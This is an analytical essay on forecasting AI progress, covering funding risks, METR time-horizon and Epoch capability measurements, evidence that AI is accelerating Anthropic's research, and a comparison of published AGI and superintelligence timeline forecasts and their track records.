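Money could run short even while every technical trend still looks good. Infobae's *Otra vez la burra al trigo* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, hardly more than at the end of September and almost 20% below its target for the quarter. OpenAI did not confirm the figures but said its business revenue had doubled in the third quarter. Four of its computing contracts total about $710 billion over several years, or 14 times its annualized revenue. If paid evenly over five years, they would cost $142 billion a year.

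Investors noticed, and on 4 December shares in Oracle and CoreWeave, which sell computing power to OpenAI, fell by 9.4% and 12%. Pueyo (2026), in *Where Will AI Stocks Go from Here?*, had already pointed out in the summer that Google had spent more cash than it earned for the first time, and that many large companies were trying to cut their AI bills. He also worried about cheap Chinese models. Investors have put up enormous sums in the hope of large profits, but rivals who can copy a model within months may compete those profits away.

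Stanford's AI100 panel, which reviews the state of the field, concluded in November that scaling was hitting limits and that AI "is not yet paying its way" (Constantin, 2026, *Stanford AI100 report*). The claim about money fits the finances better than the claim about scaling fits Pachocki's figures, which came out twelve days later. Two months of flat revenue are weak evidence of a lasting stall. OpenAI's present annual rate is still more than 13 times its 2024 revenue of $3.7 billion.

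Carlini's main argument for a plateau is a comparison between language models and the space programme. When the United States founded NASA in 1958, it gave the agency 0.1% of the federal budget. That share grew tenfold in three years and fourfold in the next four, to about 4%. Someone extending the trend in the mid-1960s could easily have expected a moon base. Within another five years the share had halved, and it never recovered. Americans had reached the moon by brute force, and the landings earned no money. Carlini saw the same brute force in language models, whose most expensive training runs cost tens of thousands of dollars in 2019 and tens of millions five years later.

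The comparison is right that the 2.5-fold annual increase in new computing capacity has to slow eventually, because nothing can take a rapidly growing share of a budget for long. It is also right that funding can fall before engineers reach any technical limit. Carlini expected funding rounds of tens to hundreds of billions of dollars whatever happened, but did not think investors would put in hundreds of billions to trillions without clear benefits. Contracts worth $710 billion have brought the industry roughly to the level where he thought investors would need to see those benefits.

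The comparison with the moon program fits badly in other respects. NASA depended on one government, while AI companies have many investors and paying customers. Moon rockets did not get dramatically cheaper, whereas the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology, according to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. If funding fell by half, researchers could still improve their methods on the chips they already had. A financial crash would therefore most likely slow progress and bankrupt some companies, rather than halt progress for fifty years.

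### What a slowdown would do to a forecast

A forecaster may not know whether a milestone needs 10, 1,000 or a million times today's effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the gain from better methods. If computing power grows 2.5-fold a year and better methods halve the compute needed for a given result every eight months (one estimate of the average pace from 2012 to 2023), effective compute grows about sevenfold a year. The table shows the years until the milestone if both trends continue, if computing power stops growing after two years, and if the pace of improvement in methods also halves at that point because researchers are short of chips.

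| Effective compute needed | Both trends continue | Computing power stops growing | Methods also improve half as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.2 years | 1.2 years | 1.2 years |
| 1,000 times | 3.5 years | 4.9 years | 7.8 years |
| 1,000,000 times | 7.1 years | 11.5 years | 21.1 years |

The slowdown would delay a distant milestone more than a close one, because more of the remaining progress would have to be made during the slow years. Near-term forecasts are also less affected because companies have already installed or ordered many of the chips they will use in the next year or two, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have models stronger than those they sell. AI that speeds up its own development could also make up for some of the missing chips. So if a forecaster came to expect a funding crash in 2028, the date by which the milestone has a 10% chance of arriving should hardly change,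 while the date by which it has a 90% chance might move back by a decade or more.

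## What do measured trends in AI capability show, and how far can they be extended?

Nobody knows how much effective compute an ability requires, so many forecasters start from measured performance and extend the trend. Performance has risen quickly on the two most widely used measures, the time horizon and the ECI, and at Anthropic the rise has been steeper since late 2025. But both measures rely mostly on tasks that a program can grade, and AI seems limited to much shorter tasks in ordinary work. Simple extrapolation suggests that AI will be able to reliably do a year-long task in two to seven and a half years, depending on the starting point and the growth rate.

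### How METR measures a time horizon

METR uses over a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled people, who have about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can, and takes an average of the successful times. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to its results:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

P is the agent's chance of success at a task that takes a person time t, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly P falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, an agent with a 50% horizon of eight hours has an 80% horizon of two hours.

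The people METR pays know little about a project before they start. METR compares them to new hires or freelancers, and says an expert who knew the project would probably be faster. An eight-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean AI can do whatever an experienced employee does in a day. METR has found similar growth in other fields, but from very different starting levels. Agents also do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole work instead of running automatic tests on it.

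On METR's chart, the 80% horizon rose from a few seconds in early 2020 to four hours for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. In January 2026, METR estimated that the 50% horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019 and every 131 days since 2023. Its estimate for the later period had been 165 days with an older set of tasks, so changing the tasks made growth look about a quarter faster. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on that update, put the latest rate at tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months.

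These estimates became less reliable as models improved, because METR can locate a model's horizon only if the model fails some of its tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had, and Understanding AI pointed out that the apparent acceleration might therefore be a statistical artefact. In May, METR began warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present the results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and warn in the rest of the title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement. METR asked models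 to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### How Epoch AI combines benchmarks

A single benchmark is useful only for a while, because models eventually score close to 100%. The ECI gets round this with a statistical model. It gives each AI model an ability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness s, and looks for the values that best reproduce all the known scores:

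score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Two models tested on different benchmarks can still be compared through other models tested on both, just as chess ratings compare players who have never met. The size of a point is arbitrary, so a rise from 140 to 150 doesn't mean a model is 7% more capable.

In the figures Kaplan released, Anthropic's version of the index rises 39 points from Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) to Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026), or about 23 points a year.

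Epoch AI checked four measures for acceleration across the industry and found that three, including the ECI and METR's 50% horizon, had risen faster than a single straight line from 2023 would predict. (It used the logarithm of the horizon, so exponential growth would appear as a straight line.) Two lines fitted best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. But several other curves fitted almost as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

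Some forecasters convert ECI scores into time horizons. Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, gives the rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. By that rule, the horizon would have doubled almost eight times from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Fable 5.2, from the 15 minutes METR measured for the older model to about 55 hours. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's index to estimate 30 to 40 hours for the strongest available models. Naam's comparison with OpenAI's internal data implies about 8.8 hours. These estimates don't all concern the same models, but their sixfold range is a reason not to rely on any one of them.

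### Has AI begun to speed up its own development?

The best evidence on trends in AI capability comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. According to thezvi, they saw figures on training compute, staff numbers, the efficiency of training methods and scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 key employees. METR accepts no payment from AI companies for this work, though the companies give it access to their models.

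METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had earlier given a figure of 1.7, and that METR's was higher because it included new, unreleased models. METR's overall estimate is that the pace of improvement doubled, with wide uncertainty. This estimate applies only to well-specified tasks and compares Anthropic's current pace with its pace from March 2024 to October 2025. That earlier period included Anthropic's first reasoning models, so their arrival can't explain the whole change.

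METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and thought causes other than AI had probably played a large part at first. If Anthropic's pace has gone from 1 to 2 and AI now accounts for 80% of the increase, as METR estimates, its pace without AI would be 1.2, so AI would be making its progress about 1.7 times as fast. Most of this help still comes from researchers using AI as an assistant, although METR saw signs that AI working by itself would soon contribute more.

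Employees' own estimates are far higher. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, users of the strongest internal model said they were about 12 times as productive on average, double what staff had said of Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people answered them with little thought and because a company doesn't speed up as much as its individual employees do.

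Code output is a little more informative. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) used standard economic models to calculate that researchers were at least twice as productive, if the code was as good and as concise as before. Some of his colleagues disagree. Even if he is right, doubling researchers' productivity might not double the rate of progress, because they also have to wait for experiments.

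Outsiders can't check the most important part of METR's case because Anthropic, which had the right to redact the report, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. That may be true, but readers still have to rely on METR's judgement about evidence that, by METR's own account, had several plausible interpretations.

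The public evidence also supports a smaller speed-up. Toby Ord pointed out that Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, he found that the scores rose only about 1.4 times as fast as before. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* presents this as the strongest objection. It also includes a reply from the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who notes that METR based its conclusion mainly on evidence that Anthropic redacted, and that the scores were the part left public. Anthropic's speed-up also looks smaller when compared with other companies' models, perhaps because it was catching up with them. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tested METR's result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but was convinced by what he found.

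According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs accounts for much of the acceleration, and they leave open how much came from AI. This conflicts only partly with METR's findings, because a company can spend more on staff, experiments and running its models without speeding up the growth of its training runs. But it makes the 80% figure doubtful, and METR itself says it may have given too little weight to causes other than AI.

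Anthropic had set itself a threshold at the point where AI made two years of progress possible in one. Its public report in August put the acceleration below a factor of two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private numbers, which is still below two, but said that the public report had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. Anthropic has since stated in a filing for its stock-market launch that it has crossed the threshold it set itself.

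A central estimate of about two for Anthropic seems reasonable, with more weight on 1.4 than METR's headline suggests. It covers one company on gradable tasks, and could be too high or too low for AI progress more broadly. Anthropic's growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change. But its mathematics scores have hardly accelerated in a year when AI solved famous open problems, so the index may miss some of the most important progress.

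### How long are the tasks AI completes in ordinary work?

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argues that forecasters should look at what AI does inside the companies that build it. In September 2026, OpenAI published monthly figures for how often its models succeeded at internal research tasks of different lengths, and it extended the series in November. Google DeepMind released a similar chart for a single period. Naam calculates that the models succeeded 80% of the time at tasks of about nine minutes at Google DeepMind and 16 minutes at OpenAI.

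Converting the ECI to METR's scale gives estimates 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's. The original *AI 2027* scenario was off by a factor of more than 100.

The 16-minute figure is higher than the one OpenAI reported because Naam adjusted for unclear or impossible requests and for faults in the models' tools. Such adjustments matter a lot at high success rates. If one request in ten is impossible, a model has to succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. If its success rate falls exponentially with task length, this cuts its measured 80% horizon almost in half. If one request in five is impossible, no model can score above 80%. Naam says that the remaining uncertainty about the adjustment does not change his conclusions much.

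Some of the gap comes from a difference in units. METR's times come from people new to a project, and METR's researchers estimated that an expert who knew the field might work up to ten times faster. If the full factor of ten applies, the remaining gap is a factor of 3.3 at OpenAI and 4.1 at Google, or about two doublings, which AI would cover in under nine months at METR's recent rate of growth. Much of what is left could be explained by the messiness of real work, which METR has also found to reduce success.

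Naam's claim about growth therefore matters more than the size of the gap. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict. If that continued, AI performance on ordinary work would fall further behind benchmark performance every month, and dates forecast from benchmarks would be much too early.

But four months is a short time, and staff choose which tasks to give to AI. As models improve, people may hand over harder 16-minute tasks than before, so the measured horizon would rise slowly even if the models were improving fast. Staff may also avoid giving AI tasks they expect it to fail, which would make the horizon look longer than it is. A better test would give successive models the same sample of real tasks, with the messy context included. Without such a test, Naam's data are a strong reason to start an extrapolation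 from a lower level, but a weaker reason to assume slow growth.

### Why can't early data reveal a ceiling?

The time horizon could be following an exponential curve, which has no ceiling, or an S-curve, which looks exponential at first and flattens later. The simplest S-curve is the logistic:

h(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Here h is the horizon at time t, K is the ceiling, r is the initial growth rate and t₀ is the time when the horizon reaches half the ceiling. The growth rate is r(1 − h/K), so it has fallen by only 1% when the horizon is at 1% of the ceiling, and by 10% when it is at 10%.

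Suppose the horizon is now one hour and is doubling about every four months.

| Time from now | Ceiling of 100 hours | Ceiling of 10,000 hours | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 7.5 hours | 8.0 hours | 8 hours |
| 2 years | 39 hours | 64 hours | 64 hours |
| 3 years | 84 hours | 487 hours | 512 hours |
| 4 years | 98 hours | 2,906 hours | 4,096 hours |

After one year, the curves differ by less than 7%. METR's error margins are far wider than that, so no measurement could have distinguished them. After three years, the lower ceiling would be obvious, but the higher one would still be hard to tell from no ceiling.

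METR doesn't fit an S-curve to its data because it has seen no slowdown, and without one, tiny changes in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling. The original time-horizon study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which grows faster and faster until it becomes infinite at a fixed date. The exponential was a fair summary of the data up to March 2025, but a forecaster can't tell from that fit which curve the horizon will follow in 2030.

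The lack of a slowdown rules out a very close ceiling. If the data showed that growth had slowed by no more than a fifth, a logistic ceiling would have to be at least five times the present level. But that is only 2.3 doublings away, and the most interesting milestones are much further off.

Reasoning about what causes the growth can give a better forecast than extending the curve, but it can also be wrong. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that the tenfold annual growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027 as RL took up a larger share of compute, much as Ord had warned. Instead, Anthropic's progress sped up. A forecaster who was certain of a slowdown in 2026 would have been wrong about at least one leading company, though the prediction may still come true in 2027.

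### How long until AI can do a year's work?

A full-time worker puts in about 2,000 hours a year. For AI to succeed at 80% of tasks that long, its 80% horizon must double log₂(2,000/h) times, where h is the present horizon in hours. That is 7.8 doublings from the benchmark-based estimate of 8.8 hours, or 12.9 from Naam's figure of 16 minutes at OpenAI. The wait is the number of doublings multiplied by the time each one takes.

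| Time per doubling | Starting from 8.8 hours | Starting from 16 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.0 years (late 2028) | 3.2 years (early 2030) |
| 5 months | 3.3 years (early 2030) | 5.4 years (spring 2032) |
| 7 months | 4.6 years (mid-2031) | 7.5 years (mid-2034) |

Starting from 16 minutes instead of 8.8 hours adds five doublings, which would take 15 months at three months per doubling or 35 months at seven. Every wait is more than twice as long at the slower rate. Naam thinks growth at OpenAI is slower than the benchmark trend. If each doubling there took a year, the wait from 16 minutes would be almost 13 years.

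The two columns describe somewhat different achievements. In the first, 2,000 hours is the time a newcomer would need for a clean, well-specified task. In the second, it is closer to the time an expert would need for real work in a familiar setting, which is harder. A system could therefore reach the first milestone years before the second, consistent with both sets of data. Replacing the best human AI researchers probably requires a system closer to the second milestone.

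No one has tested a 2,000-hour task either. METR's data are unreliable above 16 hours at 50% success, so the calculation extends the curve far beyond what METR has reliably measured. Long projects may require skills that short ones don't, such as noticing after four months that the original goal was a mistake. But they may also be easier than the trend implies, if a system that has learned to correct its own errors over a week can do the same over a year.

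### Will AI-assisted research make the curve steeper?

All the dates in the table assume a constant doubling time. AI could shorten it by doing more and more of the research, with each model helping to build a better successor. This loop is called recursive self-improvement. Diminishing returns push toward a longer doubling time, because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first.

METR had expected these returns to make a large acceleration at Anthropic difficult, according to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of METR's report. Progress also depended on growth in compute, so a large acceleration would have required a remarkable increase in some other input. METR now thinks that input is probably AI research labour.

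Whether each doubling of the horizon comes faster than the last depends on whether research effort grows faster than the work required. Suppose every doubling takes 20% more research work than the one before. If each doubling makes AI useful enough to raise the company's total research effort by a third, the next doubling takes 1.2/1.33, or about 90%, as long. If each doubling raises research effort by only 9%, the next one takes about 10% longer. The table applies both cases to the 2,000-hour task, assuming the first doubling takes five months.

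| Each doubling takes | From 8.8 hours | From 16 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 2.3 years | 3.1 years |
| The same time | 3.3 years | 5.4 years |
| 10% more time than the last | 4.6 years | 10.0 years |

A modest difference in the strength of the loop accounts for the gap between three years and ten in the last column. That difference matters less for the nearer milestone, because its effect builds up over fewer doublings.

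The first row can't continue forever. If every doubling took 10% less time than the last, infinitely many would fit into 50 months. Long before that, progress would depend on something AI can't speed up, such as running a three-month experiment on a large cluster or building the cluster.

METR's finding of no major bottleneck covers only the next 12 months. METR was not confident in this finding because its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more. Anthropic redacted the analysis. METR also saw hints that some growth rates were still rising. So there is some evidence for shorter doubling times in 2027, at least at Anthropic and on tasks that a program can grade. There is almost no evidence for or against them in 2029 or 2030, so a forecaster should give real weight to all three rows.

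## When do forecasters expect superintelligence, and how accurate have they been?

Forecasts of superintelligence vary even more than extrapolations of the measured trends. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest views of the AI Futures Project's forecasters, who all think a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development substantially. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, polled in April and May, thought AI would not outdo good professionals in every desk job until 2050.

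The leaders of Google DeepMind are closer to the first view. They forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can do whatever people can do with their minds. Shane Legg, a co-founder, sees a 65% chance of "minimal AGI", a modest version that would match what people can typically do, before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). Demis Hassabis, another co-founder, defines AGI as having the full range of human cognitive abilities and expects it within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *"It's Soon"* (2026). People Matters' *Anthropic researcher warns superhuman AI could make humans permanently unemployable by 2027* reports a personal forecast from Tao Lin, who works on safeguards at Anthropic. Toby Ord's essay for Forethought gives his own forecast, the average on the prediction site Metaculus,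 and a sceptical forecast from Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Median or stated chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | 10 November 2026 | SAR | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | 10 November 2026 | TED-AI, which beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% before 2028, depending on the author |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | November 2026 | SAR | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
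| Shane Legg | 25 November 2026 | Minimal AGI | 65% before 2028 |
| Demis Hassabis | October 2026 | AGI | Late 2028 to late 2029 |
| Tao Lin | 2026 | Broadly superhuman AI | About the end of 2027 |
| Metaculus users | About 2025 | AGI | About five years away |
| Toby Ord | 2026 | AI that could take over the world and doubles the rate of technological progress | 2038 (80% interval: 3 to 100 years away) |
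| Ege Erdil | 2025 | Full automation of remote work | 2045 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if it happens this century |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | The same | 2050, if it happens this century |

Forecasts differ partly because they are about different milestones. AI that beats top experts (TED-AI) can also do what people typically do, so Legg's 65% for minimal AGI is compatible with a much lower chance of TED-AI. Metaculus's best-known AGI question requires a robot that can assemble a model car, so someone who expects slow progress in robotics should give it a late date, whatever they think of language models.

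But definitions can't explain the gap between the AI Futures Project and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. Beating a 90th-percentile professional is easier than beating the best expert in the world, yet the panel expects it two decades after the AI Futures Project expects the harder milestone. The word "every" makes the panel's milestone somewhat harder, since a single occupation where AI lags could delay it for years. The panel also answered before the mathematical results of the autumn and before METR's study of Anthropic. Even allowing for both, the two groups expect different futures.

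### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Project bases its forecasts on a simulation of AI research at a leading company. It runs the simulation many times with different values for the quantities nobody knows, and counts how often each milestone arrives by each date. Every run goes through three stages:

1. **Coding.** This stage ends with the automated coder, AI so useful that the company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it.
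2. **Research judgement.** AI learns to choose which experiments are worth running, which the authors call research taste. Chips for experiments are scarce, so even perfect programmers would waste them by testing poor ideas. When AI can do both the coding and the choosing as well as the best people, it is an SAR.
3. **Self-improvement.** The SAR builds better AI researchers, which leads to TED-AI and then to superintelligence. The speed depends on whether research judgement improves faster than new improvements become harder to find.

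The first stage requires an estimate of how capable AI must be to automate coding. The AI Futures Project first based this estimate on METR's time horizon, but nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would have. In August 2026, the group added two other methods. One extends the trend in AI companies' revenue. The other, which the group trusts most, extends the trend in coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers.

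An uplift of 1 means that AI doesn't help at all, so the authors assume that the gain above 1 grows exponentially. If u is the uplift now, U the uplift of an automated coder and d the time in which the gain doubles, the wait is:

d × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1))

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who founded the project, set u at 2, U at 20 and the doubling time d at five months. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028. A doubling time of three and a half months would give November 2027, and one of eight months would give June 2029.

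The doubling time is hard to estimate. In surveys of Anthropic staff, the reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, implying a doubling about every two months. The forecasters raised this to about three and a half months because the later survey concerned an unusually strong model. Kokotajlo raised it further, to five, partly in deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower.

Evidence on the second stage is thinner. Eli Lifland, a forecaster with one of the best records in public tournaments, estimates that the best researchers' judgement is worth about four times a median researcher's. In preliminary tests by P-Zero Research, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts, but only on tasks with checkable answers. METR found that models are poor at designing new tests. If research judgement is more like designing tests than like solving checkable tasks, the second stage could take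 much longer than the first.

In August, three methods for estimating when the automated coder will arrive gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. The agreement justified a little less confidence than he took from it, because the same few people chose the inputs to all three methods, and they acknowledge that they may have unknowingly favoured their existing views.

Lifland and Brendan Halstead also adjust the model's results by hand. Lifland moves his dates later to allow for mistakes in the model. He did the same in 2025, when the previous model gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder and he said 2030, which he now thinks was closer. Halstead lowered the model's chance of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%.

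### How the dates have moved

When the project published *AI 2027* in April 2025, Kokotajlo thought 2027 was the most likely year for an explosion in AI capability, but his median forecast was 2028. His co-authors' medians were later still, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. The scenario's main author therefore thought the explosion would probably not come as early as the scenario described.

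The December 2025 version of the model forecast the automated coder for May 2031 and superintelligence for July 2034. The technology journalist 一色 (2026), in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, called this a postponement of about four years. But that figure compares Kokotajlo's most likely year, 2027, with a median based on Lifland's inputs, 2031. The forecasters replied in January that they had never been confident of 2027, and they changed the model's default to Kokotajlo's inputs (Longterm Wiki, *Clarifying How Our AI Timelines Forecasts Have Changed Since AI 2027*). Their dates had moved later, but by less than the headlines implied.

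They then moved earlier again in 2026.

| Date | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | SAR | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | SAR | 2027 | 2027 |

An SAR can do everything an automated coder can and more, so the last two rows show a bigger change than the dates alone suggest. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains the April change. Kokotajlo had assumed that METR's time horizon was doubling every five and a half months, but revised this to four months after seeing results from new models. He was also so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he cut the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. The first revision was based on measurements, but the second was based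 on his judgement of how one model felt to use, and it lowered the required horizon by about one and a half doublings.

The forecast dates barely changed in August, but the forecasters clarified that they were predicting how fast AI could develop if only technical limits held it back. Some had assumed this before and others had not, so comparisons with their older forecasts are slightly unreliable.

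The big change in November came from METR's study of Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues take it to mean that AI was speeding up progress to 1.7 times the rate it would otherwise have been. In August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model.

They responded with several new calculations. One extended the recent improvement in research judgement in a straight line and gave an SAR between July and September 2027. Another extended Anthropic's figures on the share of its research done by AI, and gave late 2027. Extending employees' estimates of their own productivity gave mid-2028. They also took the full model, kept only the runs in which AI had sped up progress by as much as METR found, and got a median of February 2027. The median moved later when they also required the runs to match an estimated speed-up of 1.2 times in May.

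These calculations provide little independent support for one another because most use data from one company. The February date also depends on a small group of runs that had a very low probability in the model, so the model may be wrong. Suppose a forecaster was 90% sure of the model in August and thought that, if it was wrong, a speed-up this large had a 50% chance of happening. After seeing the speed-up, their confidence in the model should fall to 0.036/(0.036 + 0.05), or about 42%. More than half of their new forecast should then be based on something other than those runs.

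The measurement may also be wrong, since METR's range was wide and Ord's estimate of the total acceleration was only 1.4. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts of this kind already overstate what AI does on real research tasks. Mowshowitz accepts much more of METR's case, but puts the probability of an SAR in 2027 at under 50%. He writes in his newsletter, thezvi, that he would be surprised, but not shocked, to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. His odds seem better supported than the AI Futures Project's.

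### What should a series of revisions look like?

Forecasters who use evidence well can't predict the direction of their next revision. Suppose someone gives TED-AI a 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, and thinks there is an even chance that next year's news will raise this to 60%. Then they must expect the news to lower it to 20% otherwise, because the two outcomes have to average 40%. If they expect to say 60% next year whatever happens, they should say 60% now.

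This rule applies to the probability of a fixed event, such as arrival by 2030, but not to the median date. Suppose a forecaster gives the milestone a 10% chance of arriving each year if it hasn't already arrived. The median is about six and a half years away, and it moves back a year after each year without an arrival. Repeated delays can be consistent with a sound forecast, because the forecaster also gave the milestone a 10% chance of arriving in each of those years. But the forecast implies an 88% chance of arrival within 20 years, so 20 delays in a row would be good evidence that 10% was too high.

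Kokotajlo's median forecast moved later between 2024 and the end of 2025, then earlier during 2026, so it has not drifted steadily in one direction. It moved earlier three times during 2026, but the August move was tiny. Even if all three had been large, there is a one in four chance that three moves go the same way when each is equally likely to go in either direction.

The record at Metaculus looks worse. Ord notes that the average forecast there went from about 50 years away to about five in the space of five years, so the expected date became about 40 years earlier. In large surveys of AI researchers, forecasts shortened by about 30% between 2022 and 2023. ChatGPT came out between those surveys and was a real surprise, which can justify one big revision. A long series of revisions in the same direction suggests that forecasters were taking in the evidence too slowly and could have done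 better by asking what they expected to believe a year later.

Mowshowitz makes the same criticism of those who changed their minds in November. He argues that METR's report should not have surprised them, because OpenAI and Anthropic had been describing their internal pace for months. His argument has some merit, but it was reasonable to believe METR more, since the companies had an interest in sounding fast and METR did not.

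### How certain are people with short timelines?

Before the November update, Kokotajlo published a distribution for TED-AI that was much broader than you would expect from someone often described as thinking superintelligence is about to arrive. According to Ord, it peaked in 2028 but gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median was 2030, and the 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. The forecast put 28% on the current American presidential term, 35% on the next, 13% on the one after that, and 24% on 2037 onwards.

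The project's November forecasts put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Kokotajlo's earlier distribution put it between 10% and 27%, so even the lowest new figure is a clear increase. But a much higher chance of early arrival does not rule out a late one. If the chance of arrival before 2028 rose from 20% to 50%, and every later year lost probability in proportion, the chance of arrival in 2037 or later would fall from 24% to 15%. The median would be at the end of 2027, but the 80% interval would still extend past 2037.

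These figures assume that no government or company deliberately slows development, so a real forecast should be even wider. Someone who thinks there is a one-in-three chance of a slowdown that rules out TED-AI before 2028 would lower 50% to about 33%.

### Who has been right so far?

The best numerical record of forecasters' accuracy comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022. The institute asked superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) and specialists in several fields for probabilities on many questions. In 2025, it compared their answers with what had happened. Four questions concerned AI performance, and the table shows the probability each group had given to the actual results.

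| Result by mid-2025 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, an exam in many subjects | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| A gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, especially the superforecasters, who expected the Olympiad result in 2035, while the experts expected it in 2030. If the four questions were independent, these probabilities would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four depended largely on whether language models would keep improving quickly, so the evidence is closer to that from a single question, which would favour the experts by two or three to one.

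Newer results are similar. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with actual progress over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and experts underestimated it less. Only company leaders were mostly too optimistic, by a small amount. Todd suggests reading their "in six months" as "in six to 18 months". His own March 2025 forecast, which critics had dismissed as hype, also underestimated progress.

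The *AI 2027* scenario was somewhat too fast. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised this to about 75%, and by August they put it at 70–90%. The scenario also predicted that China would bring its AI companies together in a national project by mid-2026, which did not happen as far as they could tell. Its biggest numerical error was about how much attention the public would pay to AI. However, they now think reality is five months ahead of the scenario in how much AI speeds up AI research. Scott Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that an earlier forecast by Kokotajlo, from 2021, was a "basically reasonable history" of the following four years, though Alexander had by then helped to write *AI 2027*.

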